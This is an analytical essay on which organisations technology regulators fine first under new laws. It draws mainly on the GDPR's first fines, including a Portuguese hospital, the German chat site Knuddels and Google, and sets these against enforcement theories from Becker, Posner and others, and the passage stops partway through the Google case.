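# Who new technology regulators fine first, and what that teaches about AI rules

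## What counts as a first fine, and what would chance alone predict?

A first fine is the earliest monetary penalty that a particular authority formally imposes under a particular law. Companies and their lawyers watch for it because a regulator with a new law to enforce usually has far more possible cases than it can pursue, and its first cases are the earliest hard evidence of how it will choose among them. That choice now matters for artificial intelligence too, since the EU's AI Act and similar laws create new powers to fine companies that build or use AI systems. Older laws on privacy, competition, finance and online platforms already have a record of first cases.

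The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, has one of the best-documented enforcement records. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue (Daigle and Khan, 2022, *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe*). In the law's first six months, they fined a Portuguese hospital, a German chat site and a private individual in Austria. The law is best known for later fines against Google and Meta, including Google's first in January 2019 and Meta's record €1.2 billion fine in May 2023.

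GDPR fines are associated with technology giants because those companies received the largest ones. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), based on the law firm CMS's public database of GDPR fines, lists 2,685 fines with a known date and amount, totalling €6.11 billion. The ten largest, all against Meta, its subsidiary WhatsApp, TikTok, LinkedIn or Uber, make up about 69% of that sum. Daigle and Khan found that nearly 450 of the 900-odd fines up to December 2021 were below €10,000, and that together these made up less than half a percent of the total fined in that period. The big sums are a poor guide to who gets fined first, because that question is about cases, and counting cases gives more weight to hotels, hospitals and people with a camera pointed at the neighbours.

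### The stages of a case

A case usually begins with a complaint, a notification that the law requires a company to make, or a story in the press. The authority then investigates, often with an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers. If it thinks it has found a breach, it may send a notice of intent, which tells the company what penalty to expect and gives it a chance to respond. The authority then issues the decision that imposes the fine, which the company can appeal or pay. The public may hear about the case at any point or not at all.

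The German chat site went through most of this quickly. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2018), the state's data protection authority, hackers stole the data of about 330,000 users in July 2018 and published it in early September. The company reported itself on 8 September, and its own disclosures showed that it had stored passwords in plain text. The authority fined it €20,000 on 21 November, 74 days after the report, and announced the fine the next day without naming the company. Schmidt identifies it as Knuddels in *Germany's first fine under the GDPR offers enforcement insights*.

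Oberschelp de Meneses reports in *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* that the Portuguese authority fined the hospital €400,000 on 17 July 2018 but did not publish its decision, and that the fine became public only when the hospital announced it would contest it. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, list the first recorded GDPR action in each of 22 countries and date the hospital's fine to 15 December 2018. The hospital is fifth on the list by that date, and the first target in Europe is the individual in Austria, but the hospital would be first if the list used the July date.

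Notices of intent cause a similar problem. The same list gives British Airways, in July 2019, as the British entry, but that was only a notice, and the fine came in 2020. Appeals can also change the list years later. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon and sent the case back to the regulator, according to CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026). Yearly totals also depend on which stage of a case is counted. For 2025, MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* (2026) reports 414 newly registered cross-border cases, but 1,299 procedures under the one-stop-shop, the system that lets one lead authority handle a company's case for the whole EU. Of those procedures, 572 ended in final decisions.

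The formal decision is the most usable marker because it has a date and a sum, whereas investigations often stay secret. But a regulator that opens cases against a large company and a small shop at the same time will probably finish with the shop first, so the first fine may not show whom the regulator first chose to pursue. Investigations and notices should therefore be counted separately. It also helps to check which law a penalty falls under. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2025) suggests that some authorities spent the early GDPR period on legacy cases that the new law did not yet cover.

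### Size, visibility and the type of breach

A target's size, how well the public knows it, and how ordinary its breach is are three different properties, though people who argue about whether regulators go after "big names" tend to treat them as one. The Portuguese hospital was large but hardly famous outside Portugal. Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office, classes an enterprise as large if more than 249 people work there, and the hospital had 296 doctors alone. Too many staff could open patient files, and the system held 985 doctor profiles for those 296 doctors. This was a common kind of breach, as weak security is the third most frequent ground for GDPR fines in the CMS database.

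A famous firm's breach can also fall into a common legal category. CMS files Meta's €1.2 billion fine under "insufficient legal basis for data processing", the category with the most fines. But Meta had unlawfully transferred personal data out of Europe on an enormous scale, which small firms in the same category have usually not done. The category is too coarse for a fair comparison, which has to look at the conduct itself.

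Comparing first cases across different laws takes the same five facts about each.

| Fact | How to code it |
|---|---|
| Size | Large if the whole corporate group employs more than 249 people; note the number of people affected separately |
| Visibility | Prominent only if the firm was large and widely known to the public before the case |
| Type of breach | Common or unusual, judged by the conduct in other cases under the same law |
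| Source of the case | Complaint-led if it began with a complaint or a mandatory notification; own-initiative if the authority opened it on its own decision |
| Reach of the law | Whether small firms had to comply at all |

Size has to mean the size of the whole corporate group, because authorities often fine a subsidiary, and a local office with forty staff may belong to one of the largest companies in the world. Publicity from the fine itself doesn't count towards a firm's prominence, because otherwise every first target would count as prominent.

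The source of a case matters because a regulator has much less say over its target when the case is reported to it. Knuddels counts as complaint-led, even though no complaint was needed, because the company filed a breach notification. The Portuguese authority opened the hospital case on its own initiative, acting on a newspaper article, according to National Law Review's *GDPR Enforcement Action That Did Not Involve a Data Breach*.

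Reach is the easiest of the five to forget. If a law binds only the largest platforms, a large first target is not evidence that the regulator prefers large targets. Geography can have the same effect under a law that covers everyone. Several of the largest technology firms have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on their cases. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the Irish authority issued four fines in 2025, averaging about €133 million, while German authorities, which apply the same regulation to a very different set of companies, issued 499, averaging about €96,000.

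### Two baselines

The first case we would expect from a regulator with no preference for any kind of target depends on the meaning of "no preference," which has two natural readings.

On the equal-chance baseline, every violator is equally likely to come first. Nearly all firms are small, so nearly all first cases would involve small firms. The EU had about 34.0 million enterprises in 2024, of which 99% had fewer than 50 people, 0.8% were medium-sized, and 0.2% were large, according to the Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Large firms drive nearly half of EU’s €10.9 trillion in value added* (2026). If 22 national authorities each picked one enterprise at random, the chance that any of them picked a large one would be about 4%.

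The people-affected baseline assumes that a violator's chance of being fined first is proportional to the number of people it affects. This would happen if every affected person were equally likely to complain and the regulator took up the first complaint it received.

Suppose 1,000 firms all break the same rule. Ten of them are large and have 60% of all users. The other 990 share the remaining 40%.

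- Equal chance: the probability of a large first target is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%.
- People affected: the probability of a large first target is the large firms' share of users, or 60%. Each large firm has on average a 6% chance of coming first and each small firm about 0.04%, so any given large firm is roughly 150 times as likely to come first as any given small one.

Neither of these imaginary regulators knows which firms are famous, so a large firm being fined first does not by itself show trophy hunting. For that, we would need to see large firms fined first more often than their share of affected people predicts, which here means more than 60% of the time.

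In this example, a large first target is stronger evidence than a small one. It is 60 times as probable on the people-affected baseline as on the equal-chance one, whereas a small first target is only about 2.5 times as probable on the equal-chance baseline as on the people-affected one (99% against 40%). If the first fines from five separate regulators fell on three small firms and two large ones, the evidence would still favour the people-affected baseline by more than 200 to 1.

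The 60% is invented, and business statistics don't include user numbers, but they do offer rough substitutes. Large firms account for 37% of employment and 49% of value added in the EU, and for 51.3% of turnover in the preliminary figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (2025). Employment is a sensible weight for workplace rules, since CMS lists employee complaints among the frequent triggers of GDPR investigations. With these weights, the chance that the first target is a large firm is roughly between one in three and one in two. It could be much higher for online services, where a handful of firms can have most of the users.

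Both baselines leave things out. Using Eurostat's 0.2% as the share of large firms among violators assumes that large and small firms break the rule equally often, and nobody knows whether they do. Large firms have more data to mishandle, but they also have more lawyers to prevent violations. The statistics also cover only businesses that sell on a market, so they exclude the private individual in Austria and probably the public hospital in Portugal. Such targets are not rare. Daigle and Khan counted more than 80 GDPR fines on public bodies by the end of 2021.

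### Limits of the evidence

There are few first fines to study because each authority has only one under each law, so a law with a single enforcer yields a single observation. Under the people-affected baseline in the example above, five regulators in a row would begin with a large firm about 8% of the time. A run of six would fall below the customary 5% threshold, but these calculations assume that regulators choose independently, and in practice they read each other's decisions.

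Much of the record is also missing. Of the 22 first actions that Miller and colleagues list, eight have no named target, not counting the two against private individuals. After the hospital case, the Portuguese authority fined three private entities and withheld their names, according to Andersen's *GDPR Implementation and Enforcement*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, counted 2,161 fines in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. The CMS database grew by 440 entries in the year to March 2026. The two periods do not quite match, but the public record seems to include about one fine in five. The gap is wider in Germany, where authorities issued 499 fines in 2025 alone, while the database holds at most 106 complete German entries for the whole period since 2018.

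The fines missing from the record are probably mostly small ones against little-known parties. CMS observes that some countries publish fines of a few hundred euros while others seem to publish only the larger ones, and no authority could keep a fine on Google secret for long. If a prominent firm appears to have been fined first, an obscure party may have been fined earlier without anyone recording it, while an unrecorded earlier fine on a prominent firm is much less likely. Findings that ordinary parties were fined first are therefore more reliable than findings that famous firms were.

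Small cases are also less well documented. Miller and colleagues put Austria's first fine at €300, while Schmidt reports an early Austrian fine of €4,800 for illegal video surveillance. It is unclear whether these are the same case.

Judging whether a breach was typical is even harder, because nobody can count the violators that regulators didn't catch. CMS notes that a whole industry with many fines may break the law more often, or may just get more attention from the authorities.

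## Why would a regulator start with a famous firm, or with an ordinary one?

A regulator that can't pursue every case has good reasons to start with either a famous firm or an ordinary one. A case against a famous firm attracts publicity and may help many people at once. An ordinary firm is easier to beat, and the regulator may have to deal with it anyway because somebody has complained.

### The case for a famous firm

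The usual argument is deterrence. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A would-be offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught times the fine. If a firm saves €50,000 by ignoring a rule and sees a 2% chance of a €1 million fine, the expected penalty is €20,000, so the firm will keep ignoring the rule. Fleury's *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (2019) explains that, because enforcement also costs money, Becker looked for the combination of punishment and probability of being caught that minimises society's total loss, which leaves some crime unpunished.

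Firms act on their own estimate of the probability of a fine, and under a new law they have almost no evidence to base it on. Suppose 10,000 firms are in the position just described. If they all hear about a fine and raise their estimate from 2% to 6%, the expected penalty rises to €60,000, and obeying the rule becomes cheaper for all of them. If only 50 firms hear about the fine, it changes at most 50 decisions. On this view, a first fine is useful mainly for the publicity it gets.

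The argument for starting with a famous firm depends on other firms treating the fine as a warning. A hotel owner who reads about a fine on Google may instead conclude that the regulator is too busy with Google to pursue the hotel.

A regulator might also start with a large firm because it can prevent more harm that way. One order against a platform with 50 million users can protect more people than a thousand orders against hotels. This reason applies even to large firms that few people have heard of. A data broker that holds records on half the population would be an excellent target for reducing harm, though a poor choice for attracting publicity.

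Another motive is the agency's own reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of how the US Food and Drug Administration came to regulate medicines, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that an agency's power rests largely on what its audiences believe about it. Those audiences include legislators, courts, companies and the press, and they variously care about results, technical skill, fair procedure and whether the agency protects the public. A new regulator has little reputation, and beating a famous firm would quickly give it a good one, but losing would just as quickly give it a bad one. Reputation is therefore a reason to start with a famous firm only if the regulator is fairly sure of winning. An agency that doubts its case may protect its reputation better by starting with a less famous one.

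### The case for an ordinary firm

Large firms have the money to contest everything, including whether the law applies to them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a thesis written before the GDPR took effect, suggests that some data protection authorities hesitate to impose sanctions when a dispute about the law's scope is likely. Such a dispute is especially risky under a new law, because a narrow court ruling also limits the regulator's power over other firms.

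An ordinary case can also settle a legal point cheaply. *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (Posner, 1974) argues that a rational agency will especially favor cases that matter as precedent but involve little money. A firm that never expects to face the regulator again has no reason to spend heavily on contesting a legal principle. But the agency will use that principle in every later case, and other firms may change their conduct when they learn of it.

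A quick win against a small firm may not set a binding precedent, because those usually come from appeal courts and small defendants often settle or pay. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department filed 650 cases in the 1970s, but according to Kirkpatrick's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Seventies*, they produced very little new case law because few reached the appellate courts. A quick win may still show other firms how the regulator reads the law, but it doesn't show that a court agrees.

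Regulators often have less choice than these arguments imply. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on 70 interviews conducted in 2022 and 2023 with staff at the authorities of all 27 member states. It reports that many authorities put complaints ahead of their other work because they were short of money and staff. Some interviewees said their authority could not open its own investigations at all. Many complaints were trivial but still needed an answer, and people increasingly went to court over late answers.

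In the GDPR's first year, the Austrian data protection authority opened roughly one in twelve of its investigations on its own initiative. IAPP's *GDPR at One* reports that the authority investigated each of the more than 1,600 complaints it received and started another 143 investigations itself. Complaints and breach reports also guided the authority's priorities.

British law gives regulators more discretion. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to ICO enforcement procedural guidance* (2026) describes Delo v Information Commissioner, in which the Administrative Court accepted that the UK privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), may decide how far to pursue a complaint, as long as it does so rationally. The relevant factors include the likely merits of the case, the likely outcome of investigating further and whether the complainant has another way to enforce the law.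 The first two factors favour pursuing an easy case, whether the firm is famous or ordinary.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator shouldn't begin with fines. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades. If a firm doesn't put things right, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the top suspends or withdraws the firm's licence. Most cases should end near the base, because persuasion is cheap and most firms will cooperate if they believe the regulator is able and willing to impose the harsher penalties.

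The pyramid supports starting with an ordinary firm only in that it gives no weight to fame. The regulator first fines whoever it could not persuade to comply, which could be a small trader who ignores letters or a very large company that can afford to hold out.

The ICO has run something close to a trial of the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes three years in which the ICO dealt with public bodies mainly through guidance, audits and published reprimands, with a few exceptions such as a £750,000 fine on the Police Service of Northern Ireland. Open Rights Group's *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024) argues that the approach failed, and points to repeat offenders, including the Ministry of Defence. Ayres and Braithwaite never expected persuasion to work without a credible threat of tougher penalties, so repeat offences don't refute their theory.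 The offences do suggest that a regulator can't rely on the lower levels alone for long.

### A model of the choice

A regulator can combine these considerations by multiplying the benefit of winning a case by the chance of winning, then dividing by the work involved. The numbers below are illustrative.

- An ordinary case has a benefit of 2, a 0.9 chance of success and a cost of 1 staff-year. It returns 2 × 0.9 ÷ 1 = 1.8 per staff-year.
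- A prominent case has a benefit of 30, a 0.6 chance of success and a cost of 10 staff-years. It returns 30 × 0.6 ÷ 10 = 1.8 per staff-year.

The returns are equal, so a small change in either case decides the matter.

| Change | Ordinary case | Prominent case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Publicity raises the prominent case's benefit from 30 to 33 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Better defence lawyers cut its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
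| Delays raise its cost from 10 to 12 staff-years | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Similar earlier cases cut the ordinary case's benefit from 2 to 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.8 |

Two regulators with the same law and values could make different choices, one starting with a famous firm and the other with an ordinary one, because one expects slightly more press coverage or has slightly better lawyers.

A prominent case takes ten staff-years, so a regulator with only six will bring ordinary cases. A regulator with ten can bring either one prominent case or ten ordinary ones, and the expected benefit is 18 either way. But the prominent case has a 40% chance of producing nothing, while the ordinary ones should produce about nine wins. A regulator that has to show its legislature some result in its first year will be strongly tempted to bring the ordinary cases.

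The order of cases matters too. Suppose a win against an ordinary firm settles a legal point and raises the chance of winning a later case against a famous firm from 0.6 to 0.7. That adds 3 to the expected benefit of the famous case, more than the 2 that the ordinary win is worth in itself. A regulator that mainly wants to fine a famous firm may therefore have good reason to fine an ordinary one first.

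### The simple case ends first

A regulator can fine an ordinary firm first without planning to, even when most of its staff are working on a famous one, because the ordinary case may finish sooner. If five people spend two years on the famous firm's case and one person spends a year on an ordinary firm's case opened the same day, the ordinary firm is fined first.

Adding staff doesn't fully solve this, since much of a long case is spent waiting for documents, the firm's replies and other authorities. Under the GDPR, a case against a large platform usually crosses borders, unlike most cases against local hotels. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) cites the difficulty of running the one-stop-shop for cross-border cases as one reason enforcement had been limited.

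The more small cases there are, the less likely the prominent firm is to be fined first. Suppose the prominent case takes exactly two years and each of five ordinary cases has an even chance of taking longer, an assumption that favors the prominent case finishing first. If all six end in fines, the prominent firm is fined first only if all five ordinary cases take more than two years, and the chance of that is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

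A prominent first fine reveals more about a regulator's priorities than a small one, because if a long case finishes before many short ones, the regulator probably started it early or assigned it a lot of staff.

### How agencies have chosen in practice

Posner's chapter is the classic attempt to explain an agency's caseload with this kind of calculation. In the model, the agency has a fixed budget and maximises the sum, across its cases, of each case's benefit times the chance of winning it. That chance depends on what both sides spend: p = e × c ÷ (c + d), where c is the agency's spending on the case, d is the defendant's, and e is how effective the agency's spending is, which is high when the law is well settled.

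How an agency should divide its budget depends partly on how much defendants spend in response. In Posner's main example, the agency has $50 to spend on 20 small cases worth $10 each and 5 large ones worth $40 each, so each group is worth $200 in total. It does best by spending $1.66 on each small case and $3.36 on each large one. A large case is worth four times as much as a small one but gets only about twice the money, partly because its defendant spends $8.44, compared with $2.14 in a small case. About two-thirds of the budget goes to small cases. The agency expects to win 87% of those and 43% of the large ones.

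Posner then compared the model with the record of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law. The FTC spent more than five times as much on an average antitrust case as on an average case about mislabelled textiles or furs. But it spent about as much in total on advertising and labelling as on antitrust, even though almost everyone thought antitrust mattered more. The textile and fur statutes required little evidence, while antitrust cases were much riskier. In a sample of contested cases from 1938 to 1965, 44% of the antitrust cases were dismissed, compared with 20% of all cases.

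Posner's model fits well, but he tested it on one agency with crude categories, and it treats that agency as a single decision-maker. Other researchers looked at the people inside agencies, who can matter as much to the choice of cases as the expected return. In *Decision to Prosecute*, Weaver (1980) studied how the Justice Department's Antitrust Division selects its cases, and treated selection as a question about the organisation. Robert Katzmann did similar work on the FTC. In *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*, a review of Katzmann's book, Pitofsky describes how a change in the FTC's selection methods changed the kinds of cases it brought, while economists gained influence in an agency that lawyers had traditionally dominated.

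There is less evidence of this kind about privacy regulators. Aaron Ceross interviewed case officers at the ICO for a paper published in 2018. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises his finding that limited resources affected the office's enforcement priorities and its preference for cooperation over confrontation. That fits the choice model, since a regulator without the resources for a long fight can still cooperate. A lack of resources can also end a prominent case. A headline carried in ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* attributes the end of the ICO's investigation into a data breach at the airline EasyJet to "limited resources".

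The same constraint appears across Europe. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* combines a survey of 18 authorities with 16 interviews. Almost half of the authorities described strategies strongly aimed at deterrence, but many of them lacked the money and expertise to carry those strategies out. An authority's stated priorities are therefore a poor guide to whom it will fine first.

### Do caseload statistics reward easy cases?

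Critics often suspect that regulators bring so many small cases to make their annual reports look good. Ten fines on small firms give a regulator ten entries, while a case against a large firm may add nothing for years.

There is some evidence of a budgetary motive. Posner noted that congressional hearings on agency budgets dealt mainly with workload. In Europe, *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* found that some authorities that declared a soft strategy still ran many investigations and issued many fines, and that this was associated with a link between their budgets and the fines they collected. Open Rights Group's *ICO enforcement overview* found that direct marketing and data security made up 79% of the ICO's actions since the GDPR took effect. It found only two cases, Experian and Ticketmaster, in which the ICO started with one of those subjects and went on to enforce against something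 more complex.

Posner replies that a sensible agency would bring mostly small cases even if nobody counted them. Minor violations are plentiful, so the fiftieth small case is nearly as easy to win as the first, but a regulator soon runs out of major violations it can prove. Moving money from small cases to big ones could therefore reduce the total good the agency does. Posner adds that if the FTC were merely incompetent, it would lose often, but it did very well when courts reviewed its decisions.

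A high success rate doesn't show that a regulator is serving the public, because a regulator that wanted to inflate its statistics would also pick cases it was sure to win. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know how much good the cases did, and Posner had no direct measure of that.

Privacy regulators can also reply that their cases reflect what reaches them. People complain about nuisance calls, and the law makes companies report security breaches, so a caseload full of both may be weak evidence of what the regulator would prefer to do. This defence is fair for an authority that must handle every complaint, but weaker for the ICO, given the discretion the court recognised in Delo. When the ICO consulted on new enforcement guidance in late 2025, experts told Hodge (2025) that the regulator should say more about how it would prioritise cases.

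The FTC's history suggests that it brought small cases at least partly by choice. Pitofsky, then one of its commissioners, cites Posner's count of the 614 competition cases that the agency began from 1960 to 1964. About 89% were straightforward charges under the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against price discrimination that critics thought the agency applied too literally. From 1975 to 1979, the share was 6%. Between those periods, the agency came under heavy public criticism, and new leaders began actions against oil companies, car makers and breakfast cereal firms.

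The FTC's antitrust budget had also doubled and then tripled, which may have helped it bring bigger cases. In Posner's model, though, a bigger budget barely changes the mix of cases. Raising it from $50 to $60 in one pair of examples leaves the large cases' share at 31%. Money matters more in the choice model, where nobody can bring part of a case, but it would be surprising if money explained a fall from 89% to 6% without the new leadership. The old commissioners had some reason to prefer small cases. The new cases proved extremely long and complicated, the government lost many of its major antitrust cases during the 1970s, and by 1980 Congress was debating whether to cut the FTC's powers.

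## Who was fined first under the GDPR?

Authorities in about thirty countries began enforcing the GDPR on the same day, so it offers a better test of these ideas than any single agency's record. Of the 22 countries with a recorded first action by September 2019, only four began by fining a famous organisation. One of the four was France, whose €50 million fine on Google was about thirty times the total of the other countries' first fines.

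As Daigle and Khan explain, the GDPR applies to any company in the world that processes the personal data of people living in the EU. It also binds hospitals, schools, town halls and sometimes private individuals, such as a householder whose camera films the street. Small companies are covered too, so an exemption for them can't explain why an authority starts with a large one.

The ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, applies to breaches of the basic principles, such as using data without valid consent. For poor security or a late breach report, the ceiling is half as high. Both ceilings were a huge increase on earlier limits. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) notes that the French authority fined Facebook €150,000 in 2017, which was then the maximum.

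In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority doesn't accept the objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. In purely local cases, a single authority decides.

### The first action in each country

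The table below lists the first actions that Miller and colleagues compiled from the CMS database and regulators' press releases. The last two columns add each target's size and prominence, judged by the tests set out earlier.

| Country | Date listed | Fine | Target | Large? | Prominent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 27 Sep 2018 | €300 | Private individual | No | No |
| Czech Republic | 25 Oct 2018 | €388 | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
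| Germany | 21 Nov 2018 | €20,000 | Knuddels, a chat site | No | No |
| Bulgaria | 4 Dec 2018 | €500 | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Portugal | 15 Dec 2018 | €400,000 | Barreiro Montijo hospital | Yes | No |
| Hungary | 18 Dec 2018 | €3,200 | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | 21 Jan 2019 | €50,000,000 | Google | Yes | Yes |
| Malta | 18 Feb 2019 | €5,000 | Lands Authority | Unknown | No |
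| Poland | 26 Mar 2019 | €220,000 | Unnamed (Bisnode, according to press reports) | Yes | No |
| Italy | 17 Apr 2019 | €50,000 | Rousseau, a political party's online platform | No | No |
| Lithuania | 16 May 2019 | €61,500 | MisterTango, a payments firm | No | No |
| Belgium | 28 May 2019 | €2,000 | Individual (a mayor) | No | No |
| Spain | 11 Jun 2019 | €250,000 | LaLiga, the football league | Yes | Yes |
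| Denmark | 15 Jun 2019 | None given | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Norway | 15 Jun 2019 | None given | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Netherlands | 18 Jun 2019 | €350,000 | Haga Hospital | Yes | No |
| Romania | 27 Jun 2019 | €130,000 | UniCredit Bank | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 8 Jul 2019 | Notice only | British Airways | Yes | Yes |
| Greece | 30 Jul 2019 | €150,000 | PwC Business Solutions | Yes | Yes |
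| Sweden | 20 Aug 2019 | €18,630 | A municipal school in Skellefteå | Yes | No |
| Latvia | 26 Aug 2019 | €7,000 | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cyprus | 15 Sep 2019 | None given | Unnamed | Unknown | Unknown |

Eighteen of the entries have published fines, which total about €51.7 million. The mean is about €2.9 million, but the median is €35,000, halfway between the fines on Knuddels and Rousseau. Google's fine makes up about 97% of the total, and the mean of the other 17 is about €98,000.

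Two hospitals, a school and a land authority received four of the 18 fines. That isn't very surprising, because such bodies hold sensitive data and give many employees access to it. Daigle and Khan list 15 countries that had fined national or local government bodies by the end of 2021. Some countries exempt their public sector from GDPR fines entirely, so the list may understate how often public bodies broke the rules first.

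Most of the breaches with known details were ordinary too, such as weak security or careless disclosure. In the two exceptions, LaLiga's app used fans' phone microphones to detect bars showing matches without a licence, and the Swedish school used facial recognition to take attendance.

### Corrections to the list

The date listed for the hospital's fine can't be right, because Härting, a German law firm, cites a newspaper article from nearly two months earlier, 22 October 2018, about the hospital's plan to contest the fine. Sharma, in *GDPR Case Study*, also dates the fine to October. But Enforcement Tracker's *Public Hospital*, an entry in the CMS database itself, gives 17 July, as does Oberschelp de Meneses. That is only 53 days after the law took effect, which leaves little time for an inspection, a defence and a decision, so July may be the date of the inspection. Even an October date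 would move the hospital from fifth place to second, after the Austrian individual.

An Austrian betting shop, also a small target, may have been fined before the Austrian individual. It was fined €4,800 because its camera filmed too much of the pavement. Nieman Lab's *One year in, GDPR fines haven't hit publishers* (2019) counts three Austrian fines in the law's first year, all for illegal video surveillance, so the €300 and €4,800 fines are probably separate cases.

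The list gives only a date in June 2019 for Denmark and Norway, but both authorities had acted in March. The Danish authority proposed a fine of 1.2 million kroner (about €160,000) for the taxi company Taxa 4x35, which had kept customers' phone numbers from almost nine million trips for too long. This was only a recommendation because the courts impose GDPR fines in Denmark, and Nieman Lab described the case as still pending that May. The Norwegian authority fined the municipality of Bergen about €170,000 because login details for more than 35,000 pupils and staff had been accessible to other users of its computer system.

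The British entry is only the ICO's notice of intent to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach. The ICO issued the actual fine, about a tenth of that amount, in October 2020. Although it had pursued this famous airline early on, it finished a case against a London pharmacy first. In December 2019, it fined Doorstep Dispensaree, which supplied care homes, £275,000 for leaving about 500,000 documents, some with medical details, in unlocked containers behind its premises.

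The list has smaller gaps too. According to Nieman Lab, Cyprus had issued four fines and Latvia at least one, of €2,000, by May 2019, but the list dates both countries' first actions to later that year. Nieman Lab also mentions Greek fines on phone and oil companies before the PwC fine, though these may fall under older law.

Some apparent counterexamples are fines under older law. The Dutch authority fined Uber €600,000 before it fined Haga Hospital, but for a breach in 2016, before the GDPR applied. France had also fined Uber, Bouygues Telecom and Dailymotion under older law before it fined Google. Counting these as GDPR cases would overstate how inclined regulators were to fine well-known companies first.

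Counting Bergen and the pharmacy, there are 20 first fines. The median rises to about €56,000, and Google's share of the total fined falls to 96%. British Airways drops out, leaving Google, LaLiga, UniCredit and PwC as the four prominent targets.

The comparison with the two baselines leaves out individuals, hospitals and public bodies, so it covers 15 targets from the corrected list. Five were large: the four prominent ones and Bisnode, a business-data group little known outside its industry. Five were not large: Knuddels, Rousseau, MisterTango, Taxa 4x35 and Doorstep Dispensaree. The other five remain unidentified, but the four with a published fine paid €7,000 or less, so they were probably small.

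About a third of these first fines went to large firms. If every violator had been equally likely to be fined first, almost certainly none of them would have been large. If the chance had been proportional to the number of people affected, roughly measured by employment, we would expect large firms to have come first 37% of the time, or in five or six of the 15 cases. Authorities seem to have started with large firms about as often as the size of those firms would predict. Fifteen cases are too few to distinguish a true rate of 33% from one of 50%, but they don't support the idea that regulators sought out prominent firms.

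### The hospital

The Portuguese data protection authority, the CNPD, inspected the Barreiro hospital after reading about it in a newspaper. The hospital had no written rules for creating accounts or for matching staff members' access to their jobs. Nine technical employees had the same access as doctors, and doctors of any specialty could read any patient's file. Only 18 accounts were inactive, and the hospital had last deactivated one in November 2016. According to IAPP's *First GDPR fine in Portugal issued against hospital for three violations*, the CNPD fined the hospital €150,000 for giving too many people access, €150,000 for failing to keep the data confidential and €100,000 for inadequate security.

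The hospital argued that the government hadn't yet formally appointed the CNPD as the GDPR authority, and that the Health Ministry had supplied the computer system. The CNPD replied that existing Portuguese law already gave it the power to supervise data protection, and it held the hospital responsible for its own accounts.

The CNPD may have had another reason to make an example of a public hospital. An early draft of Portugal's new data protection law exempted public bodies from fines, and the CNPD objected that this would violate the principle of equality and weaken citizens' rights. IAPP notes that the fine is consistent with that objection. Nothing shows that the CNPD chose the hospital for that reason, and open access to health records is serious enough to explain the case. Still, the fine was unusually large for Portugal, where Andersen reports that the next three were for €20,000,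 €2,000 and €2,000.

### The chat site

Knuddels made a more basic mistake than the hospital by storing passwords in plain text. It did this so that a filter could check messages for the passwords and stop users from sending them to strangers. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg, the company had knowingly broken its duty to keep data secure.

The authority nevertheless fined Knuddels €20,000, or about six cents for each user whose data the hackers took. The company had warned its users promptly, told the authority about its failings and rebuilt much of its security within weeks. The authority also took into account that the fine and the security work would together cost the company a six-figure sum. The authority's head, Stefan Brink, said it had no interest in competing to impose the highest fines.

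The authority had hinted at this policy a month earlier. According to slides on its fining practice from a conference held by BvD (2018), Germany's association of data protection officers, the fining office could drop a fine if a company behaved especially well after a breach. Such leniency is practical because a harsh fine on a company that had disclosed its own failings would have discouraged others from disclosing theirs.

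Cleary Gottlieb's *First German Fine Issued Under the GDPR* (2018) identifies Knuddels as the first party fined by a German authority. Knuddels may not have been the first, since Daigle and Khan list another German fine from 2018, also for €20,000, against an unnamed party for mishandling the reporting of a data breach.

### Google

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group None Of Your Business complained about Google to the CNIL, the French authority. The French group La Quadrature du Net filed a complaint three days later on behalf of about 10,000 people. Google's European headquarters are in Dublin, so one would have expected Ireland to lead the case. On 1 June, the CNIL sent the complaints to the other European authorities to find out which authority had jurisdiction.

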